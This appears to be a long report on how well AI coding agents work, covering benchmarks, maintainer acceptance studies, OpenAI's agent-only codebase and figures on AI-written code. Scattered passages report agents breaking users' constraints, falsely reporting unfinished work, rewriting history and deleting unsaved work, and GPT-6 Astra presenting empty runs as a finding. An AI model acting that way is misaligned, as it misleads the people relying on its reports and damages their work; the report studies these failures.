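Most episodes did little harm. In 90.5%, the developer lost only time and some trust, and nearly all the damage to code or systems was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to undo, for example when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Developers were watching, though, and may have caught other mistakes before they spread. In the episodes that visibly ended with a fix, 91% of the fixes came after the developer objected. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the study counted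 only episodes in which somebody objected, and more than 90% of episodes had no visible ending.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Faulty code and misdiagnoses made up a shrinking share of these episodes, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. Because the total fell, agents may still have broken constraints less often than before. Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers can easily reward code that passes its tests, but find it harder to score whether a model follows a user's rules or reports unfinished work honestly.

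### What a vague request costs

If gaps in a request lead agents to misread what the user wants, asking questions should prevent many of those mistakes. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents short requests for whole programs and letting them question a simulated user.

The researchers started with 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages and produced a full description of what each one does, averaging about 6,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They cut each description to a request of about 280 tokens and stored the missing details separately. The agent must build the program from the short request, without seeing the original code, and may ask up to 16 questions. A language model plays the user, but it can answer only from the stored details, so it cannot make up new requirements. Automatic tests then compare the finished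 program's output with the original's.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, at 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 37.2%. No model built more than 13 of the 480 programs without an error. Yet Opus 4.8 had uncovered 70% of the hidden requirements, and GPT-5.5 had uncovered 74%.

To see how much of the difficulty came from vagueness, Peng and colleagues varied the request on 50 of the smaller projects. Four of the six models did best with the full description from the start. Those four did worse when they got the short request with all the stored answers attached. They then had the missing facts without needing to ask, but the facts were scattered through a list of questions and answers. Somebody who organises requirements into a coherent document is therefore doing useful work, even if the agent could have got every item by asking.

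Extra questions helped only up to a point. The model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when it could ask eight questions and 37.4% when it could ask 16. With 24 questions, it uncovered more requirements but passed 34.4% of the tests, a drop that may be due to chance.

Examples made a much bigger difference. With ready-to-run examples in its folder, each pairing an input with the correct output, GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of the tests instead of 37.4%. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, so the gain probably came from being able to run them and immediately see what was wrong. For the export button, a person could supply three sample orders, one with a comma in the address, and the exact file the button should produce from them. Writing that file takes a few minutes and no programming, but the person has to know what it should look like.

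Asking questions also does little to make up for a rule that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or summarising an access log. It compared complete instructions with versions in which the goal, background information or constraints were unclear or missing.

When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some runs were unfinished because the agent had sensibly stopped to ask. When constraints were unclear or missing, the share completed fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, agents would have finished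 much of the incomplete work, but most of the constraint violations would have remained.

The likely reason is that an agent gets stuck without a goal but has no sign that a rule is missing. Told to export the orders, it will produce a working file that includes every customer's phone number if no one has said to leave them out. Agents seldom ask anyway, so it is much safer for a person who knows of such a rule to state it in advance.

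### Which of these inputs could disappear

Hashimoto had to do some of this work only because the agent fell short. If it had fixed the disappearing notice in the first session, he would not have needed to write four more prompts or research the layout of Mac windows. Better models should remove more of this work, and there are signs that they already have. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. People also began to use Claude Code more for writing and data analysis, so better models don't explain the whole decline.

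*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, using 109 tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions. A language model plays the original user and steps in when the agent's work calls for it, while keeping to what that user wanted. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work with fewer corrections. The user's wishes were the same for every agent, so the difference reflects corrections that a better agent makes unnecessary. But fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions were suitable for the benchmark, which required a clear goal and a checkable outcome. Sessions in which the user was still working out what to build were less likely to qualify.

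It is less clear whether the hand-made restructuring needed a person. Hashimoto's users would never see the view model, so its design was a technical matter, and a better AI model might have chosen distinct states without help. It would have to account for how easy the code is to change later, which its tests don't measure. Anthropic estimated that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session. Those decisions include choosing a technical approach as well as deciding what to build, so not all of the 70% are choices that only a person could make.

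In the same data, knowing how to program seems to matter less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This was by a strict measure that required evidence such as passing tests or a commit. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task did much worse than the rest. An accountant who knows how the books should balance can count as an expert here without knowing any programming. However, the measure could miss the problem Hashimoto found in his backend. The code worked, and someone unable to read it might well have committed it, which would have counted as a success.

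Hashimoto's other inputs were choices about what he wanted. He decided that an update should never interrupt anyone, and that a notice could cover a corner of the text. A model could suggest either idea, but it could not look up the right answer, and at the start Hashimoto could not have supplied it. Experiments like that of Peng and colleagues don't capture this, because their simulated user always has a correct answer. If asked where the notice should go, Hashimoto would have guessed the title bar. He made up his mind after looking at a prototype. A better model could help by producing prototypes faster, or several at once, without making the choice for him.

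People also differ in how they work out what they want, which affects which model serves them best. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and ranked five models. The top-ranked model depended on how users specified what they wanted and developed it along the way. When 16 people watched different models replay their own sessions, 14 changed their rankings.

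Hashimoto does a final review partly to check the agent's work and partly because he has a rule against releasing code he doesn't understand. If an agent fixes a fault in a way he can't follow, he removes the fix. A more reliable agent would give him fewer reasons to reject its code, but his rule would still require him to read it. Others have made a different choice, including the OpenAI team that built a product with no hand-written code.

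The export button also raises the question of whether every employee should be allowed to download customers' addresses. If the company has a written policy, an agent can find and apply it. Otherwise, someone responsible for the customers' data has to decide, because even a better model couldn't work out the answer from the code. In that case, the agent can help most by noticing that nobody has made the decision.

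## Products in which nobody writes code by hand

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a new product under a rule that nobody would type any code. Its approach was almost the opposite of that of Hashimoto, who reads everything an agent writes before he releases it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months.

Codex started with an empty repository. It wrote the first files with the help of a few existing templates, then wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that manage the repository. By February 2026 the repository held about a million lines, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and a group outside the company was testing it. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about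 ten times as long.

In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an interview from April 2026, Lopopolo recalls that for the first month and a half he worked ten times more slowly than he would have without the agent. The product is a desktop application, and early models could not build a whole feature for it. The engineers had ruled out writing features themselves, so they had to split each one into smaller pieces, work out what the agent lacked and have Codex build that too.

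### What the engineers built instead

The team first put all its instructions in one large file. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code, and its rules soon went out of date. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of designs, plans, product descriptions and security rules. The agent opens only the documents it needs. For the export button, the file might point to a page on personal data with a rule to leave out phone numbers. Automatic checks find broken links between the documents, and an agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code.

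An agent cannot use a decision that exists only in a chat or in someone's memory, so the engineers record such decisions in the repository. Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network request with no time limit. He can ask Codex to add the limit and, in the same message, to update the team's reliability document to require one for every future request.

As Codex produced more code, the engineers ran out of time to test it, so they set up the agent to run a separate copy of the application for each change and operate it through the browser's developer tools. The agent can click through the application, take screenshots, and read the logs of what the program did. With this access, it could press the export button, open the file, and find the address that had spilled into the next column before any user complained. Engineers can also set measurable goals, such as a start-up time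 under 800 milliseconds. Codex often works on one task for more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers sleep.

Other checks control how the code is organised. The team divides each part of the product into layers, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction, so the code that draws a screen can use the code that fetches the data, but not the reverse. Linters, programs that check code against fixed rules, reject changes that break this order. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault. The agent therefore gets something like L1 feedback without a person diagnosing the fault. Lopopolo says teams usually put off such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers.

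Agents also do most of the reviewing. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. In early versions, the agent that wrote the code acted on every comment, and some reviews never ended. The engineers told the reviewing agents to favour merging and raise only more serious problems, and they let the writing agent postpone or dispute comments. People can review a change before Codex merges it, but they don't have to, and by April most human review came after the merge. The team also tolerates tests that fail now and then, because it can fix mistakes easily and waiting would hold up a lot of work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly.

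Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones, so the code gradually got worse. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They could not keep up, so they wrote their preferences down as rules. One rule is to prefer shared helper functions over new ones that do the same job. Agents now search for violations on a schedule and propose fixes, most of which an engineer can review in under a minute.

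According to Lopopolo, Codex can now take a new feature from a single prompt to a merge, involving a person only when judgement is required. But the steps he lists are mostly those of a bug fix. The agent reproduces a reported fault, records a video of it, repairs it and records a second video of the application working. Whoever reported the fault has already said what the application should have done, but somebody still has to decide what a new feature should do.

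### How far the result carries

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI sells Codex and so benefits if people believe that agents can build and maintain a large product. Her article, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, approves of many of the team's methods. Her main criticism is that Lopopolo describes methods for keeping the code tidy and easy to change but doesn't explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should.

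That criticism is a little harsh, since an agent that operates the application and films the result is checking its behaviour. But Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults users found or how often the team had to undo a change. Without those figures, we know the product was useful enough for people to keep using it, but not how well it worked.

Böckeler returned to the problem in a longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She writes that linters reliably catch duplicated code and broken structure, but neither linters nor AI reviewers reliably catch a misunderstood instruction or a feature nobody needed. Most people who give agents a lot of freedom check behaviour with tests the agents wrote and some manual testing. She thinks this puts too much faith in the agents' tests. If an agent mistakenly builds the export to include every order, it will probably write a test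 that checks for every order, and the test will pass.

The estimate of a tenth of the time is weaker evidence than the line count, because no second team built the same product by hand. A human team might also have built something much smaller. The million lines include documentation and internal tools, some of which exist only to help the agents. Codex also rewrote parts of public code libraries, because an agent can sometimes work more easily with code it can see in full. The engineers didn't have to worry about the cost of using the model. Latent Space puts the market price of a billion tokens, roughly what the team used each day, at $2,000 to $3,000.

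The team also had no old code to work around. Lopopolo warns that the single-prompt results depend on how this repository is set up, and that nobody should assume they will carry over without a similar investment. He also doesn't know whether the structure will hold up over several years. Böckeler doubts that adding such a harness to an older program would always be worth the effort. She compares it to running a code checker on a program that has never had one and drowning in alerts.

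There is a little evidence that older systems are harder for agents. *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the company DesignVerse that unmanaged agents used a firm's own code less than 60% of the time on such systems. For example, an agent might write a new export function for the orders table instead of reusing the application's existing one for invoices. The figure comes from DesignVerse's own report, so it deserves some caution.

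Like OpenAI, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, finds that agents need this much supervision from software. Willison (2026) quotes him as arguing that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person. Cherny lists linters, tests, automated security reviews and automated tidying, and warns that without them the code can become messy and hard to maintain.

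### An older program and an independent author

Willison also describes agents rewriting an established program, Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and which Claude Code is built on. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and was tired of worrying about crashes. Many came from memory-handling mistakes that another language, Rust, rejects before a program can run. In 2026 Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, which took 11 days and added more than a million lines of code.

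Sumner spent most of that time watching the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the process that was producing the code instead of fixing the code by hand. Other agents reviewed the work and tried to find faults in it. Claude Code switched to the new version in June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

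This partly answers the doubt about older programs, but Bun had the unusual advantage of tests containing about a million individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and the agents could compare almost anything they wrote with what the old program did. Models completed far more of the FeatureBench tasks when researchers let them see the tests, and Bun's tests covered a whole product. The software developer Paul Dix objects that crediting the tests makes the achievement sound too easy, since the result is complex and now runs on millions of machines. This is a fair defence of what the agents built, but a rewrite reproduces behaviour that people settled years ago, while a new feature such as an export button has no earlier version to copy.

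Sumner is also an insider, since he works at Anthropic and had early access to a version of the model that the company later released as Mythos and Fable. The tokens would have cost a customer about $165,000.

Willison mentions no such connection to the model's maker for Graham Dumpleton, a veteran Python developer known for the widely used tools wrapt and mod_wsgi. In August 2026 he released wrapture, a library that lets programmers record what passes through a function or change what it returns during a test. An AI assistant wrote every line of the code and documentation under his direction. The project was a few weeks old when Willison wrote about it, so it is too early to know how well it will last.

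Dumpleton insists that this was not vibe coding. He had worked on the same kind of problem for many years, knew what the result had to be, and designed it himself. Baumann and colleagues' line count would still classify wrapture as vibe coding, along with a program made by someone who could not read its code.

### What "AI writes most of our code" measures

Far more companies report what share of their code AI writes than describe how they built a particular product. These shares depend heavily on what a company counts. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged. The share came closer to 90% only if the count included all useful code, even scripts that someone runs only once.

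Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the narrower count, which includes only lines that reach production and that the company can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include files that other programs generate and some of Claude's lines that the tracking misses, so not all of them are hand-written. The latest figure comes from documents Anthropic filed before going public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported it in October, and 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) gave more detail from a revised filing in November. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside Sonar's survey of 1,149 technology professionals.

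| Whose code | Period | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, as estimated by Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to the company's codebase |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
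| People in Sonar's survey | 2025 | 42% on average | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by their own estimate |

AI's share of code at Anthropic was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so the rise since then is real even if the definitions shifted a little. Google's share also rose, from 50% in the autumn of 2025. The difference between Google and Sonar's survey respondents is less meaningful, because the survey covers an earlier period and counts code that AI only helped with.

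Individual programmers can have AI write all their code well before their employers reach that point. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Cherny had not written any code for more than two months. A few months earlier, Redwood Research had estimated that AI wrote about half of the code across Anthropic.

AI can write a high share of the code without people writing any less. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day and then starts using an agent that adds another 900. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes 100 lines a day.

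In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times an engineer's daily output in 2024. Much of it may be automatically generated or wrongly attributed. Many of Anthropic's engineers surely write less code by hand than they used to, but Claude's share of the code cannot establish that, because the total grew so much.

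More code also doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects was also somewhat high. By the third quarter, according to 金融界, each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. It is hard to believe that useful output grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, although the eightfold and 45-fold figures may not measure code in exactly the same way.

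Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without an agent the errors would probably have remained. Those fixes raise AI's share of the code without taking over work a programmer was doing.

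A 45-fold increase in code should not be read as an equal increase in progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling does not mean that programmers were only twice as productive, because better models also depend on computing power and research ideas.

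Code also has to pass review before anyone can use it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. OpenAI's team avoided much of this delay by letting agents approve changes, which a bank or a hospital might not allow.

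Anyone can inspect public repositories, which might make them a better source than companies' own reports. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million of them for traces of agents, using data up to April 2026. Some agents save their work under their own account, some add a line to each commit message, and others leave only a settings file in the project. By combining these clues, the researchers found over 320,000 commits a month by agents.

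That is a minimum, and the true figure is probably much higher. A search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits in the data up to October 2025, but searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157. GitHub Copilot had left settings files in 92,276 projects by the end of 2024 but marked fewer than 0.5% of commits. How common an agent appears can also depend on the kind of record. Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent but hardly appeared among the commits.

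GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025, or some 83 million a month. 320,000 would be less than half a percent of the monthly total, but that share reflects how seldom agents leave a recognisable trace more than how much code they write. Even a clear trace doesn't show what share of the lines an agent wrote, because a commit message that names Claude as co-author could accompany a feature Claude wrote alone or one in which it made a single small correction.

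## Whether the finished code is good enough to accept

Code can produce the right output and still fail review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ program. The program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the task was to send them all through one new function, LOG_WARNING. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the screen output would pass, but the project's maintainer considers this a reason to reject the change. If someone later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning.

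The export button could have the same kind of fault. Suppose an agent copies the code that exports invoices instead of reusing it. The button works and every test passes, but when the customer in Germany complains about the commas, the team has two copies to fix and may remember only one.

### METR's experiment with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often test results differ from maintainers' decisions about whether to accept code. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, and solutions that agents had already produced in runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Four maintainers of the projects then decided whether they would merge the solutions. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests.

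The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models: three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Except for those in a small side check, all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers where any change came from and asked them to review it on GitHub as they normally would. However, the projects' automatic checks were not available for such old versions of the code, and the maintainers had to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

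Reviewers are inconsistent, and some send back code that others would merge. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written solutions, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over minor problems.

METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Solutions that fail the tests count as refused. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human-written solution passes the tests. METR reports the gap between the two scores with and without this adjustment, and the average percentages in the table are calculated from those gaps and the 68% baseline.

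| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After the adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

Even after the adjustment, then, maintainers would refuse a little over 40% of the solutions that pass, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

The baseline is the least certain part of this calculation because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human code could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, since their own projects had merged them. That would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse, but neither this nor the small sample is enough to account for the whole gap.

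The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more often that its solution did not work. Claude Opus 4 was accepted barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet, though more of its failures were only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a meaningful share of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The gap between passing tests and being accepted is therefore only partly due to fussy reviewers, because the tests also missed real faults.

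METR does not take the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise after reading the reviewer's comments. An agent could probably fix many of the quality problems once someone pointed them out, but that requires someone to read the code closely. The gap is therefore still a fair measure of the risk of merging any code that passes the tests.

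The tasks were also small, with human-written solutions averaging about 17 lines, far fewer than most features need. No model in the study is newer than Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025.

The age of the models matters more if the gap closes quickly. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks at about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and only eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, although the tasks vary too little in length for a precise estimate. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said on X that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from eight minutes to 50 in eight to 16 months. Today's best models might therefore satisfy maintainers on tasks as long as those on which Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests.

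This assumes that acceptance improves as fast as test scores do. In METR's data, acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### A harder standard and newer models

FrontierCode, the benchmark with the LOG_WARNING task, tests later models against criteria that maintainers wrote. Lu and colleagues built it at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers helped them build 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would stop a merge. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions get a score that also reflects lesser matters, such as readability.

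Programs check some of the criteria and a language model judges others. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code to confirm that they fail there, as tests of a new feature should.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each group contains the next, these averages imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. The share of solutions that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as the score, because even a mergeable solution loses some points if its code is untidy.

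These numbers don't continue METR's series, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose many of them to be hard. They still show that a model much newer than Sonnet 4.5 could meet maintainers' standards most of the time on some real work and very rarely on other work. The June scores may also be a little high, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that gives zero to agents caught looking up a solution on the internet. Stronger models than Opus 4.8 have come out since.

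### Tests that reject good code

Automatic tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of them, was a test that required a specific detail of the original programmer's solution. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted the diagrams it draws to show what kind of data each variable holds. The original programmer wrote a function called get_annotation to do this, and the tests load that function by name. That name isn't in the user's request, so an agent can solve the problem and still fail before any test runs.

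In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request didn't mention. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems. The benchmark's description covers only one of them but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the problem they were given and still failed.

OpenAI rechecked only problems that its model often failed to solve, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those that nobody rechecked.

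This finding seems to conflict with METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse any solution that failed the tests. In a side check that supported the assumption, maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one problem. Both findings can be right, because an unfair test doesn't change the result when the agent's solution is wrong anyway, and because METR did not choose the 27 problems at random. If the tests did reject more good solutions than METR found, the true gap would be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

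A model can also pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called edit_only that the request did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting in version 4.1 or 4.2. The projects and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some solutions.

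OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete feature can pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks.

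The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memorized solutions. Models have improved a great deal, but the score doesn't measure how many of the features a maintainer would want.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

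Agents also do worse than people in real projects, where decisions about code are made outside the artificial setting of an experiment. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two comparisons. In one, popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In the other, pull requests made with Claude Code did worse than those the same people had written themselves for the same projects. This makes it unlikely that agents do worse only because weaker programmers use them, although people may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep.

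Maintainers often reject pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by reason. In 31%, the problem was with the pull request itself; for example, someone else had already submitted the same work. In 24 cases, the maintainers did not want the feature or found the change excessive. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes. The most common reason for rejection was that the fix was no longer relevant, ahead of poor implementation. Volunteers have to find time to review pull requests that an agent can produce in minutes, and about one in six of these fixes had sat untouched for a long time.

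Acceptance is an imperfect measure as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Eighteen did so, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't show that the change had made the program faster. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which ran a code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, also concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

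### Finished work against a professional standard

Outside open source, a client or an employer usually decides whether work is good enough, and two recent tests are meant to reproduce that judgement. One is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, and the index measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed.

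Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both only a little older, scored about 21%. The 2.5% figure is now badly out of date as evidence of what agents can't do.

The index is only weak evidence of how well agents build software, though. Its projects span 23 fields, and many are in fields such as architecture, product design and animated video. An agent that fails to animate a logo may still be very good at adding an export button. The overall score doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 does better or worse than 41.3% on the programming projects.

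Epoch AI tested AI models on work that its staff do regularly. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about the same background information as a new employee, and got one attempt with no help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

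The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% of the way to being automated. The criteria a model misses may be the hard ones, and somebody has to find each mistake before fixing it. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

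In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models. This would have misled anyone who read the report without checking how the experiment was set up.

Models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, which is encouraging for anyone delegating a well-defined feature. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff have partly handed that job over to the model.

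Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in one kind of work, analysing a data centre. The evidence is limited to about eleven tasks at one research organisation, and Epoch's standards may be higher than most employers'. But the result fits what maintainers found. Agents now get most of a job right, and the remaining faults are often ones a person has to look for.

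### Whether the standards will loosen

A good objection to much of this evidence is that maintainers may be rejecting code for reasons that will soon stop mattering, if agents are going to maintain it. Many rules about code exist because people have to read it. People lose track of long functions, forget that a second copy exists and get annoyed by inconsistent names. An agent asked to change LOG_WARNING could search the whole program in a few seconds for lines that bypass it. METR concedes that review standards may change substantially as agents write and review more code.

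The engineers at OpenAI who type no code let agents approve one another's changes. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers of public projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactorings, changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Many of these triggered new warnings from a code checker, often while clearing old ones. This doesn't prove that standards have fallen, because maintainers may always have ignored such warnings.

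The reply addresses only some of the reasons for rejecting code. A change that fails to fix the reported problem, or that breaks something else, is just as bad if an agent will be the next to work on the code. Security faults, which are more common in vibe-coded work, are also just as bad, because they harm the program's users.

Code quality rules that help only human readers, such as a preference for short comments or a certain layout, could well disappear. Rules about structure may matter even more to agents, since Codex copied the bad patterns it found in the repository of Lopopolo's team. The maintainer's objection to the LOG_WARNING code is about structure. An agent could find the stray lines later, but only if it checked for them, and the first agent wrote them even though it had been told to put every warning through the function.

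If standards loosen, maintainers will accept a larger share of agents' code even if it gets no better. Acceptance rates will then be a poorer guide to quality, and the better test will be how much trouble the code causes when a person or an agent has to change it.

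## What happens when the feature has to be extended

When the finance department asks for a choice of dates, the agent has to extend the export button it wrote earlier. Wang and colleagues designed FeatureArc to test how well agents extend their own work. Agents did much worse on whole features than on single requests, largely because they didn't notice their earlier mistakes.

### Features that grow in stages

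FeatureArc contains 73 features from 53 open-source projects. To make a task, Wang and colleagues searched a project's history for a series of changes that each extended the same feature. They removed those changes to create the starting code, then put them back one at a time, which gave them a correct version of the program for every stage. They used these versions to check each stage's tests. The features have two to ten stages, with an average of 3.6.

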